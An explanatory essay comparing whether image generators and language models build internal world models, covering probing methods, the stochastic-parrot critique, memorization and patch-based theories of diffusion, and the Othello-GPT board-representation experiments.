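# World models in image generators and language models: how the two debates compare

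## The question put to both kinds of model

As the term is mainly used here, a world model is a representation inside a neural network of the state of whatever produced its data, such as the distances between objects in a photographed scene or the positions of pieces in a board game recorded as a list of moves. Researchers disagree about whether networks build such representations when they are trained only to predict data. The networks may instead combine surface statistics, meaning regularities among the pixels or words themselves, well enough to look as if they had world models. Researchers disagree about both image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture, and language models such as GPT and Llama, which continue a text. Both kinds of network are self-supervised, meaning that they learn to predict hidden or later parts of their data without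 being given labels for depth, position or anything else a world model would contain.

### What the two training tasks reward

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The last layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

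Training a model to predict the next token rewards only good probabilities for that token. The board game Othello is the clearest example of what this training leaves out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a network with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The network is trained on lists of random legal moves, with no board, disc colors or rules. The best forecast therefore gives every legal move the same probability, but which moves are legal depends on a board that the network never receives. Ordinary text is a less clear case because some web pages give a city's latitude, although no training example is a map.

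Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it learns to remove noise from compressed versions of images. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), the main study of scene representations inside the model, describes the procedure. An encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller grid with four numbers per cell. The training procedure adds random noise to the grid, and the network has to estimate that noise, with larger penalties for larger errors. To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise and repeatedly removes some of what the network estimates to be noise, in 15 steps in this study. A decoder then turns the cleaned grid into pixels.

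The image generator is trained to estimate noise and is given no depth values. It also receives an encoding of the caption, but a caption such as "car in the street" names objects without giving their distances. Chen and colleagues chose the first version of Stable Diffusion because its training included no explicit depth information. The next version did use depth, so finding depth inside it would have proved little.

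### One picture, two explanations

When Stable Diffusion generates a car in a street, the car usually hides part of the curb behind it, and the buildings shrink toward the distance. An internal representation of the scene would explain this. Some layers would compute which regions are near and which are far, and later layers would use that information to produce the image. Learned combinations of pixel patterns would also explain it. Dark patches tend to occur under cars, and a car's outline tends to interrupt the lines that run into it. A network that had learned enough such patterns could get perspective and occlusion (near things covering far ones) right without any internal quantity that represents distance.

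More pictures of ordinary scenes would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same pictures. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes a similar point with tic-tac-toe. A program could predict every next board from a stored table of move sequences, but saying that it has a model of the game would be unhelpful.

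Neural networks can rely on surface patterns. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often in its training photographs of malignant lesions. She also cites a 2019 text model that judged whether one sentence implied another partly by how many words they shared. Both systems were classifiers, not generators, so they do not show that Stable Diffusion or Llama relies on such patterns.

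The debate over language models is older and louder than the one over image generators. Its best-known sceptical statement, from 2021, likens the models to parrots that stitch together word sequences by probability. Mitchell quotes the opposite view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind it. She contrasts him with researchers, including Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute the models' performance to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorized text. In a 2022 survey, which predates most of the experiments compared here, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a generative model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

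Sutskever's "projection" is a metaphor when applied to text, but it literally describes photographs, because a camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat surface. Distance affects the pixels through optics, whereas what a text records depends on what the writer chose to mention. Some of the information a network would need to estimate depth is therefore directly available in the pixels, so it is important to measure how much a test could recover without any learned representation.

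### Probes and baselines

Researchers in both fields study networks with probes, which are small models that predict a property chosen in advance from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations. If a probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable.

Take an invented image generator that paints a single disc, either near or far. A linear probe has to say which. On 100 test pictures, 60 of them far, it might do as follows:

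| Input to the probe | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "far") | 60 |
| The generator's noisy input grid | 80 |
| Activations of an untrained copy | 85 |
| Activations of the trained generator | 90 |

The first three rows are baselines. Training adds five points, raising the score from 85 for an untrained copy with random weights to 90. The untrained copy scores above the 60 baseline because random layers scramble their input without destroying it, and a probe can learn to undo part of the scrambling.

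In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes reading every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs already achieves, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. If the noisy grid sets the floor at 80 and the ceiling is 100, the invented probe's score of 90 covers (90 − 80)/(100 − 80), or half, of the range between them. The ceiling exists because a representation cannot contain more information about a property than the input it came from. But a network can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use, so a good probe score is evidence about the form of the information.

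A high score can also come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this using part-of-speech labeling with ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the same 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorizing each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The second probe was much better at memorizing but barely better at labeling parts of speech, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

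They also ran the linear probe on an untrained network stacked on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. Its accuracy was 96.3 percent there, 97.2 on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6 on its second, so by this measure training those layers added very little. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the two trained layers, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognizing individual words when it had trained activations. Neither high accuracy nor a narrow lead over an untrained network therefore proves whether training created a representation.

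Control tasks of this kind are hard to apply to pictures. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that such tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them even to whole sentences. A pixel has no vocabulary entry that could be given a random label. Chen and colleagues instead used an untrained copy of the image network as their control.

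### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Belinkov considers the gap between correlation and causation a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the network and on a different task, so the procedure doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

Let a, b and c be three of the disc generator's activations. The probe computes a − b and answers "near" when the result is positive. Suppose that c equals a − b for every picture the generator ordinarily produces. One version of the generator paints a disc 6 + 2(a − b) pixels wide, and another paints it 6 + 2c pixels wide. When the activations are (3, 1, 2), the probe gets 2 and answers "near", and both versions paint a disc 10 pixels wide. Their discs also have the same width in every other ordinary picture, and the probe is equally accurate on both versions.

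An intervention can tell the two versions apart. The experimenter stops the run partway, changes the activations to (1, 3, 2), which is the smallest change that makes the probe's output −2, and lets the later layers finish. The first version now paints a disc 2 pixels wide, the correct width for a far disc. The second still paints a disc 10 pixels wide, because its later layers never used a or b.

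Experiments on real language models have given mixed results on whether models use the information that probes find. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who probed for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural. They then edited the activations using the probe's gradients, which are the directions in which activations must move to change the probe's answer. The model did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement after this edit. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. Removing a property that a probe had detected accurately did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, varied the training and found that probes performed similarly whether or not the network's task required the property.

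A failed edit through a probe shows that the probe offers no control over the network, but a different edit might. The second disc generator, for example, represents depth in c, and an edit to c would work, but the probe happened to use the other copy. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) makes the same reservation about edits through probes.

### Two meanings of "world model"

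People who accept all of these tests can still misunderstand one another, because "world model" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a network has a world model if its activations represent the present state of the world behind the data. Li and colleagues deliberately adopt this sense and leave the effects of actions to later work. In the stronger sense, a world model is a simulator that someone can run forward. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) traces that usage to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, for whom a world model predicts future states of the environment. Brodjian and colleagues require a simulator to hold a state, advance it by a rule and render it into observations.

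Mitchell describes a finer scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table of stored answers is at the bottom. Next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.

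Researchers who report a world model inside an existing network usually mean something like the map, as with the Othello board, depth in Stable Diffusion and the place coordinates that others have decoded from Llama-2. Sceptics more often mean the simulator. Mitchell describes world models as compressed, simulatable and able to capture causes. She knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed models of this kind, though she counts their word-based geography as a map. Evidence that a network has a map therefore does not refute the claim that it lacks a simulator. The division between researchers and sceptics is not exact, since Mitchell reads Sutskever as claiming the simulator kind.

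The stronger sense hardly applies to still images. Stable Diffusion generates an image of a single moment, and its denoising steps are stages in making that image, not successive moments in the scene. It fits what *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a renderer, a model that produces plausible observations without recovering the complete state behind them. Discussion of simulators mainly concerns video and interactive systems, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of generative world models, judges that these still fall well short of a rigorous simulator.

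### The main works, 2020 to 2026

Chen and colleagues took their method largely from research on language models, where they say their question was already under heated debate. They describe probing as a borrowed technique, though Belinkov records that Alain and Bengio also proposed the idea for vision networks in 2016. The closer precedent is the Othello study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues trained probes for the board and then edited activations along the probes' gradients. Chen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion in the same way eight months later. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, and Wattenberg also worked on the Othello follow-up with Nanda and Lee.

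- **2020:** Bender and Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU*, question whether a system can learn meaning from the form of text alone.
- **2021:** Bender, Gebru and colleagues publish the stochastic-parrot critique.
- **October 2022:** The Othello study reports a board inside a network trained on lists of moves.
- **June 2023:** Chen and colleagues report depth and foreground inside Stable Diffusion.
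- **September 2023:** Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg show that a linear probe can recover the Othello board.
- **October 2023:** Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, decode places and dates from Llama-2.
- **June 2024:** Vafa and colleagues test whether a model predicts the same futures from the same state.
- **March 2025:** *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the Othello question with a wider range of language models.
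- **July 2025:** Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose formal criteria for a world model.
- **October 2026:** Brodjian and colleagues put Othello and a simple visual world through the same experiment, and Garg rechecks the Othello and Llama-2 probes against text-only floors.

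## The stochastic-parrot critique and its counterpart for images

According to the stochastic-parrot critique, a language model produces fluent text by recombining word patterns from its training data, without access to what the words are about. The name dates from 2021, but most of the reasoning appeared a year earlier, when Bender and Koller (2020) objected in *Climbing towards NLU* to claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. Their argument applies to any system that learns only by predicting strings of text, regardless of its size or the amount of training text.

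### The argument from form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that the expression can evoke. If someone says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed, e is the sentence and i is the request. Understanding the sentence means getting from e to i. The sentence's standing meaning, s, helps the listener do this and stays the same whoever says it (here, that the temperature is low). A second relation, C, contains the pairs (e, s).

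The argument has four steps:

1. Both relations connect expressions to things that are not language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out either relation.
4. A system that learns only from such data therefore cannot learn meaning.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, which Bender and Koller defend with thought experiments. In the best-known one, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

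O manages small talk well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O cannot build one, since he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he can send "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A finds this meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

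Bender and Koller also describe two narrower cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no examples of programs running, and then has to produce a program's output. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to output how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. The training data lack the relation that each test requires.

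The octopus story combines a claim about reference with a forecast about performance. O cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and Bender and Koller also expect his replies to go wrong eventually. They argue that people keep producing new intents, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if O looks up his replies in a table. A system that learns a procedure can handle new cases, just as a child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers she has never seen. An appendix to the paper suggested that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but later models do this easily. The forecast has held up poorly, but that doesn't settle whether O knows what a coconut is.

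Bender and Koller also limit their conclusion. They accept that a learner could conceivably learn what Java means from GitHub code if it were equipped to interpret the unit tests there, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They make the same allowance for text paired with photographs or with signs of whether a conversation succeeded. They also grant that BERT has probably learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

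### What the parrot passage adds

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as one part of a case against ever larger language models. Much of the paper concerns energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and the harm that text can do when nobody is accountable for it. Bender and colleagues deny that generated text is based on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or an idea of what the reader is thinking. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, based on the probabilities of how they combine (hence "stochastic") and without reference to meaning.

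The paper also explains why the output looks meaningful. People understand one another by estimating what a speaker believes and is trying to convey, even when reading an author they have never met. Readers do the same with generated text, so they supply part of its coherence themselves, as A did when accepting the octopus's compliment.

The paper's evidence that models succeed without understanding comes from experiments that removed accidental cues from language tests. In one, which Bender and Koller describe, Niven and Kao (2019) took a test of argument comprehension on which BERT had done surprisingly well. They added copies of the questions with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer favored one answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. This is good evidence about how BERT passed the original test, but much weaker evidence about what else language models compute, because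 a network can use a shortcut where one is available and a richer representation elsewhere.

Bender and colleagues describe language models as "stitching together" text, but they distinguish transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, from n-gram models. An n-gram model counts which words follow each short sequence, usually of five words or fewer. Transformers use much longer stretches of text, and their output can seem coherent over paragraphs. The passage leaves open what else a transformer might do with the longer context.

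### Meaning and mechanism

The parrot passage contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is about meaning, that form alone cannot supply it. The second is about mechanism, that the model only combines forms and has no model of the world.

Suppose that A and B often describe their walks: ten minutes north from the hut to the spring, five minutes east from the spring to the cliff. O will predict their messages better if he tracks where these places are relative to one another. Now suppose a biologist finds cells in O's brain whose activity matches those positions, and that stimulating the cells changes his next prediction in the way a changed map would. O is then doing more than stitching messages together, so the claim about mechanism is false of him. But if someone showed him a spring and a hut, he still could not tell which was which, so Bender and Koller's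 claim about meaning would stand.

Like a biologist's experiments, probes and interventions provide evidence about mechanism. Researchers have used them to find representations of the board in Othello-GPT, depth in Stable Diffusion and place coordinates in Llama-2. These studies neither show nor were meant to show that a network has communicative intents.

The reason Bender and colleagues give also supports only part of their claim. They write that generated text cannot have the grounding they describe because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This supports the denial of intent, but it doesn't explain why a network could not develop a model of the world as a means of predicting text. Lists of Othello moves do not involve sharing thoughts with a listener either, yet researchers could decode the state of the board from a network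 trained on them.

Bender and Koller anticipated an appeal to internal representations. They replied that such representations lack interpretations, so they cannot be standing meanings, and that they would not be enough to build a catapult, so they cannot be intents. A probe does not fully answer the first objection, because the researcher chooses the label "near" or "black disc" and so supplies the interpretation from outside.

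Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take up a more demanding test from the philosophers Yetman and Williams. Under this test, an internal feature represents X only if it helps cause the model's behavior toward X and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Researchers can test the causal part by intervening on the feature, whatever label they give it. Whether a feature that passes is also *about* X is a further philosophical question. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who think it can be, because training selects internal states for what they do and so gives them a function that they can perform wrongly.

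### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Bender still holds her position. Her encyclopedia article (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) compares current chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used a few simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Current models are more complex and draw their linguistic information from vast amounts of text, but she holds that they too fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form. She suggests that testers who see reasoning may be misinterpreting a system that models the distribution of word forms. She also argues that claims about capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how a system produces its results. Researchers who probe the networks' internal workings are trying to supply part of such a theory, so on this point their work is closer to her demand than the slogans suggest.

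Most of Bender's recent public statements concern readers. In El País' interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that people experience meaning directly when they read a language they know well, so they easily overlook that the model handled only form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that companies deliberately strengthen the illusion, for instance by having a chatbot call itself "I". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) extends the complaint to words such as "recognize" and "reasoning". It quotes a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised researchers tempted to name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead and see whether the claim still looked convincing. His advice also applies to "world model", which is one reason to define the term by tests.

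Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 authors, reads the phrase more narrowly. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), she says that the framing was meant to name an error in logic: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so when language models produce it, they conclude that the models are intelligent. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote *LLMs and World Models*.) On that reading, the phrase is a warning against inferring intelligence from fluency. Evidence from inside a network doesn't conflict with the warning, because that evidence doesn't rest on fluency.

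The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage sentence by sentence and treats "any model of the world" as a separate claim from the one about intent. He accepts that a language model may be grounded in a model of *its own* world, meaning the patterns of the language it learned from, including their biases and gaps. But he says it lacks reference to the state of our world. He thinks letting a chatbot check a live timetable to see whether a train has left changes little, since the train's position reaches the model as more text. But a person who checks the same timetable also learns about the train from text. If the objection is only that the information arrives in words, it would also count against much of what people know about distant places.

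Salvaggio concedes to one of the critics' opponents that web text includes people sharing thoughts with listeners, though he adds that the text preserves the surface of the exchange but not the intent behind it.

Some people reply that the models have changed. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) contends that the label described models that had only learned to predict web text, and that today's systems are nothing like them. Developers now train models further, for example by having people rate the answers. This further training matters more to the claim about meaning than to the one about mechanism. Ratings indicate whether an answer suited a person, and Bender and Koller had already exempted data with signals of success from their argument. The claim about mechanism is less affected because a model with such training could still get its results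 by shallow means.

Beckmann and Queloz dispute the mechanism claim directly. They describe a "deflationary view" that language models are n-gram models at an unprecedented scale, and they judge it increasingly untenable. One of their main examples is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature, a direction in the model's activations, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different wordings and languages, and reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

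The feature's responses are hard to explain as the retrieval of word sequences. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because the feature also responded to pictures. A model that handles both words and images has had access to more than linguistic form, so their argument doesn't cover it. Beckmann and Queloz also cite the two parrot papers for the deflationary view, although the 2021 paper distinguishes transformers from n-gram models.

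Their proposal is more moderate than the attack. They argue that a single model contains memorized fragments, n-gram statistics and crude heuristics alongside more sophisticated mechanisms, and that the useful question is which of these produces a given answer. If they are right, finding that a model uses a shortcut in one task is compatible with decoding a board state from it in another, and neither finding describes the model as a whole.

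### Why pictures need a different argument

The second step of Bender and Koller's argument, that the data contain only form, applies differently to photographs. The word "dog" doesn't look or sound like a dog, and Spanish speakers do as well with "perro", so words depend on a convention that speakers share. A photograph depends on its scene through optics, which requires no such agreement. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height fH/Z, where f is the distance from lens to sensor. With f at 50 millimeters, a car 1.5 meters tall makes an image 7.5 millimeters high from 10 meters away and 2.5 millimeters high from 30.

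Even given this law, a scene can be hard to recover from its image. A toy car 15 centimeters tall, seen from one meter, also produces an image 7.5 millimeters high. To tell the two apart, a viewer needs other evidence, such as the size of nearby objects or the typical size of cars. A sceptic about image generators can therefore argue that pixels underdetermine distance and that a network relies on learned patterns instead. This argument rests on insufficient information and available shortcuts, not on convention, and experiments can address it more directly than they can address the octopus argument. Drawings and diagrams follow both optical rules and conventions, so they fall between the two cases.

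Captions further weaken the case for applying the critique to image generators. In Bender and Koller's photograph test, the text and pictures are unconnected, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from pictures paired with captions. Bender and Koller accept that meaning could conceivably be learned from such pairs. A caption often names what is visible, but it seldom records why the photographer took the picture.

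Critics of image generators have mostly objected on grounds of labor and ownership instead. Bender's encyclopedia article, for example, describes the training data of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as appropriated artwork.

### Collage and memorization

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz made this charge in a copyright suit against Stability AI and other companies in January 2023. Their complaint described Stable Diffusion as a collage tool. It alleged that the program contains compressed copies of its training pictures and that its outputs derive from them. A model might infringe copyright without working like a collage. As a claim about how the model works, though, the allegation resembles the parrot passage, with pieces of pictures in place of pieces of text.

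The model is too small to hold a copy of every training image, as the literal version of the critique would require. The denoising network in the first Stable Diffusion has fewer than a billion weights, and its developers drew on a collection of more than two billion captioned images. That is less than one weight per image, though the model could still hold copies of a few.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues looked for such copies in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They chose the roughly 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in the training data, because repetition makes memorization more likely. For each picture's caption, they generated 500 images from different random noise. A model that has memorized a picture tends to produce it repeatedly, so they searched for groups of nearly identical outputs and compared those with the original. They found about 100 near-copies.

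The result refutes the claim that diffusion models never store training pictures. The copies found amount to about 0.03 percent of the captions tried, and the researchers had chosen those captions to make copying likely. The count is a lower bound, because the researchers searched for nearly whole pictures and would have missed a copied hand or background. The result therefore does not test the more interesting version of the collage charge, that the model assembles new pictures from small learned pieces.

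### A generator made of patches

A mathematical puzzle about diffusion models leads to the image version of the critique. Let the training pictures be x₁ to xₙ, and let y be one of them plus random noise of standard deviation σ. The estimate of the clean picture with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training pictures. The weight of xᵢ is proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²), so pictures closer to y count for more.

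If the training set is two one-pixel pictures, with brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 4, the weights at σ = 2 are about 0.92 and 0.08, so the estimate is about 0.8. At σ = 1, the estimate is almost exactly 0. As the noise shrinks, the weight on one training picture approaches 1. A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore end up reproducing a training picture every time. Real diffusion models usually produce new pictures, so they must depart from the perfect solution in some systematic way.

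Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli worked out one such departure in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, which first appeared in 2024. A convolutional network applies the same operation at every position and, if it is not too deep, computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the window around it in the noisy picture with windows from every position in every training picture. It then averages the center pixels of those training windows, giving closer matches more weight. The windows are large early in denoising, when the noise leaves only coarse structure, and small near the end.

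A row of six black and white pixels shows how this creates something new. Suppose the training set is 000111 and 111000, and the generator checks only windows of three pixels. The row 001110 is not in the training set, but each of its windows (001, 011, 111 and 110) appears in one of the training rows, so the generator can produce it. Each training row has one edge between black and white. The new row has two, and the generator can't detect this because no window is wide enough to contain both. Kamb and Ganguli explain extra limbs in generated pictures in a similar way. Each part of a sleeve or leg fits its neighbors, but the generator doesn't check how many sleeves or legs there are.

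The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. On sets of small images, such as handwritten digits and the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, the median r² for convolutional networks was above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). For networks that also had attention, which lets each position draw on every other, the median was roughly 0.75 on CIFAR-10. The networks with attention tended to produce more coherent objects than the formula did.

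The reason networks rely on local windows is less clear than this account suggests. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Artem Lukoianov and colleagues argued that this locality comes mainly from the training images, not from convolution. They showed that the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also relies mostly on pixels that vary together in the training set.

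When two pixels each have a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 1 is added to each, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives the second a weight of 0.24 if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.03 if it is 0.1. In ordinary photographs, neighboring pixels are much more strongly correlated than distant ones, so the estimate relies mainly on a local window around each pixel. Lukoianov and colleagues used these correlations to build a formula that matched trained networks better than the earlier one.

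Both theories describe a generator that works from surface statistics in the strict sense. Neither generator represents objects or distances, yet both produce new pictures that look plausible up close, so novelty is poor evidence for a world model. The theories' close fit to small convolutional networks shows that such statistics account for most of what appears in those networks' output.

Kamb and Ganguli's result shows less about scenes. An r² of 0.9 is calculated over all the pixels, so large areas of color dominate it. An extra leg three pixels wide and ten long covers about 3 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a formula can match nearly all the pixels and still get the number of legs wrong. Stable Diffusion also uses attention and captions and makes far larger pictures, and the patch theory fits such models less well. Moreover, a formula that reproduces a network's output does not show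 what the network computes internally. The result gives no reason to expect a representation of depth, but ruling one out would require examining the network's internal computation.

### Rules that imitate a transformer

For text, the closest counterpart is Timothy Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024). Nguyen asked how well simple rules based only on counts from the training data could reproduce a transformer's predictions. An ordinary n-gram rule looks up what followed the last few words, but his rules could also ignore some of those words. For "Tom gave the small dog a", one rule might use only "dog a", while another might use "gave the … dog a" with any word in the gap.

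For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose prediction came closest to the transformer's. That rule's most probable next token matched the transformer's in nearly four-fifths of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in about two-thirds on Wikipedia text. The lower figure for Wikipedia is unsurprising because its sentences are much more varied.

These rates overstate how well the rules work, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. If three rules predict "ball", "bone" and "hug", and the transformer predicts "bone", the context counts as an agreement. Replacing the transformer would require choosing the right rule in advance, and that choice may involve the difficult computation. Nguyen's rules describe many of the transformer's predictions without explaining how it arrives at them. Kamb and Ganguli apply the same formula to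 every picture, which makes its fit more impressive.

Agreement is also easy to reach where the wording determines the next token. After "once upon a", a system with a detailed model of the story and a system with a table of phrases will both predict "time". The remaining fifth or third of cases might contain the predictions that depend on who is holding the ball, or might be mostly near-ties between equally good words. Either possibility is consistent with the overall rate.

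A better test uses contexts in which the recent words are the same but the state of the world is different. Othello has many of these. Two games can share their last five moves but have different discs on the board, and therefore different legal moves. A rule based only on those five moves must make the same prediction for both games.

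## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from lists of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. They wanted to know whether it would form a representation of the board. Othello suits this question because its discs change color during play. A list of moves records where each disc was placed, but the disc's current color depends on later moves.

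### The rules and the training games

Othello players take turns placing discs, which are black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs occupy the center at the start, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it encloses one or more opposing discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's color. The enclosed discs then flip to the mover's color. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

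The first move shows why flipping matters. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones, so it flips. White can then play C6, because the newly black D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and White's disc on E4. If D5 had stayed white, C6 would have been illegal. But the record of the game so far is the single token C5, and D5 never appears in any game record because its disc was there from the start.

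Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorize them all, although it could memorize the replies to one opening move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves, so only the rules constrained which move came next. They withheld the board so that the network would have to infer the position from the moves. The researchers could replay each game to get an exact label for every square. Each token began as a random list of numbers, so nothing initially indicated that C4 is next to B4.

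On games outside the training set, the trained network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To test for memorization, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02 percent. Memorizing whole games therefore cannot explain the result, although short rules about parts of the board still could.

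### Finding the board and changing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They probed the network trained on random games, an untrained copy, and a network trained on about 140,000 games between human players. The table gives the lowest percentage of squares that each kind of probe misclassified at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
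|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the non-linear probes recovered nearly the whole board from the network trained on random games. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear form.

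*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-linear probe can do some computing of its own, so the one in this study might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. The untrained network offers a partial check, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong. The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned to play through whole games by itself, though it could have finished a calculation that the trained network had mostly done.

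To find out whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one disc at a time in the network's internal representation. For example, if the probe classified the disc on E6 as white, they adjusted the activations in small steps until it classified the disc as black, and then let the network continue. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original color, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier in the game. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

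They took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one, so it adds two errors. On 1,000 boards that can occur in legal play, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. After the edits, the average was 0.12, or about one wrong move per 17 boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

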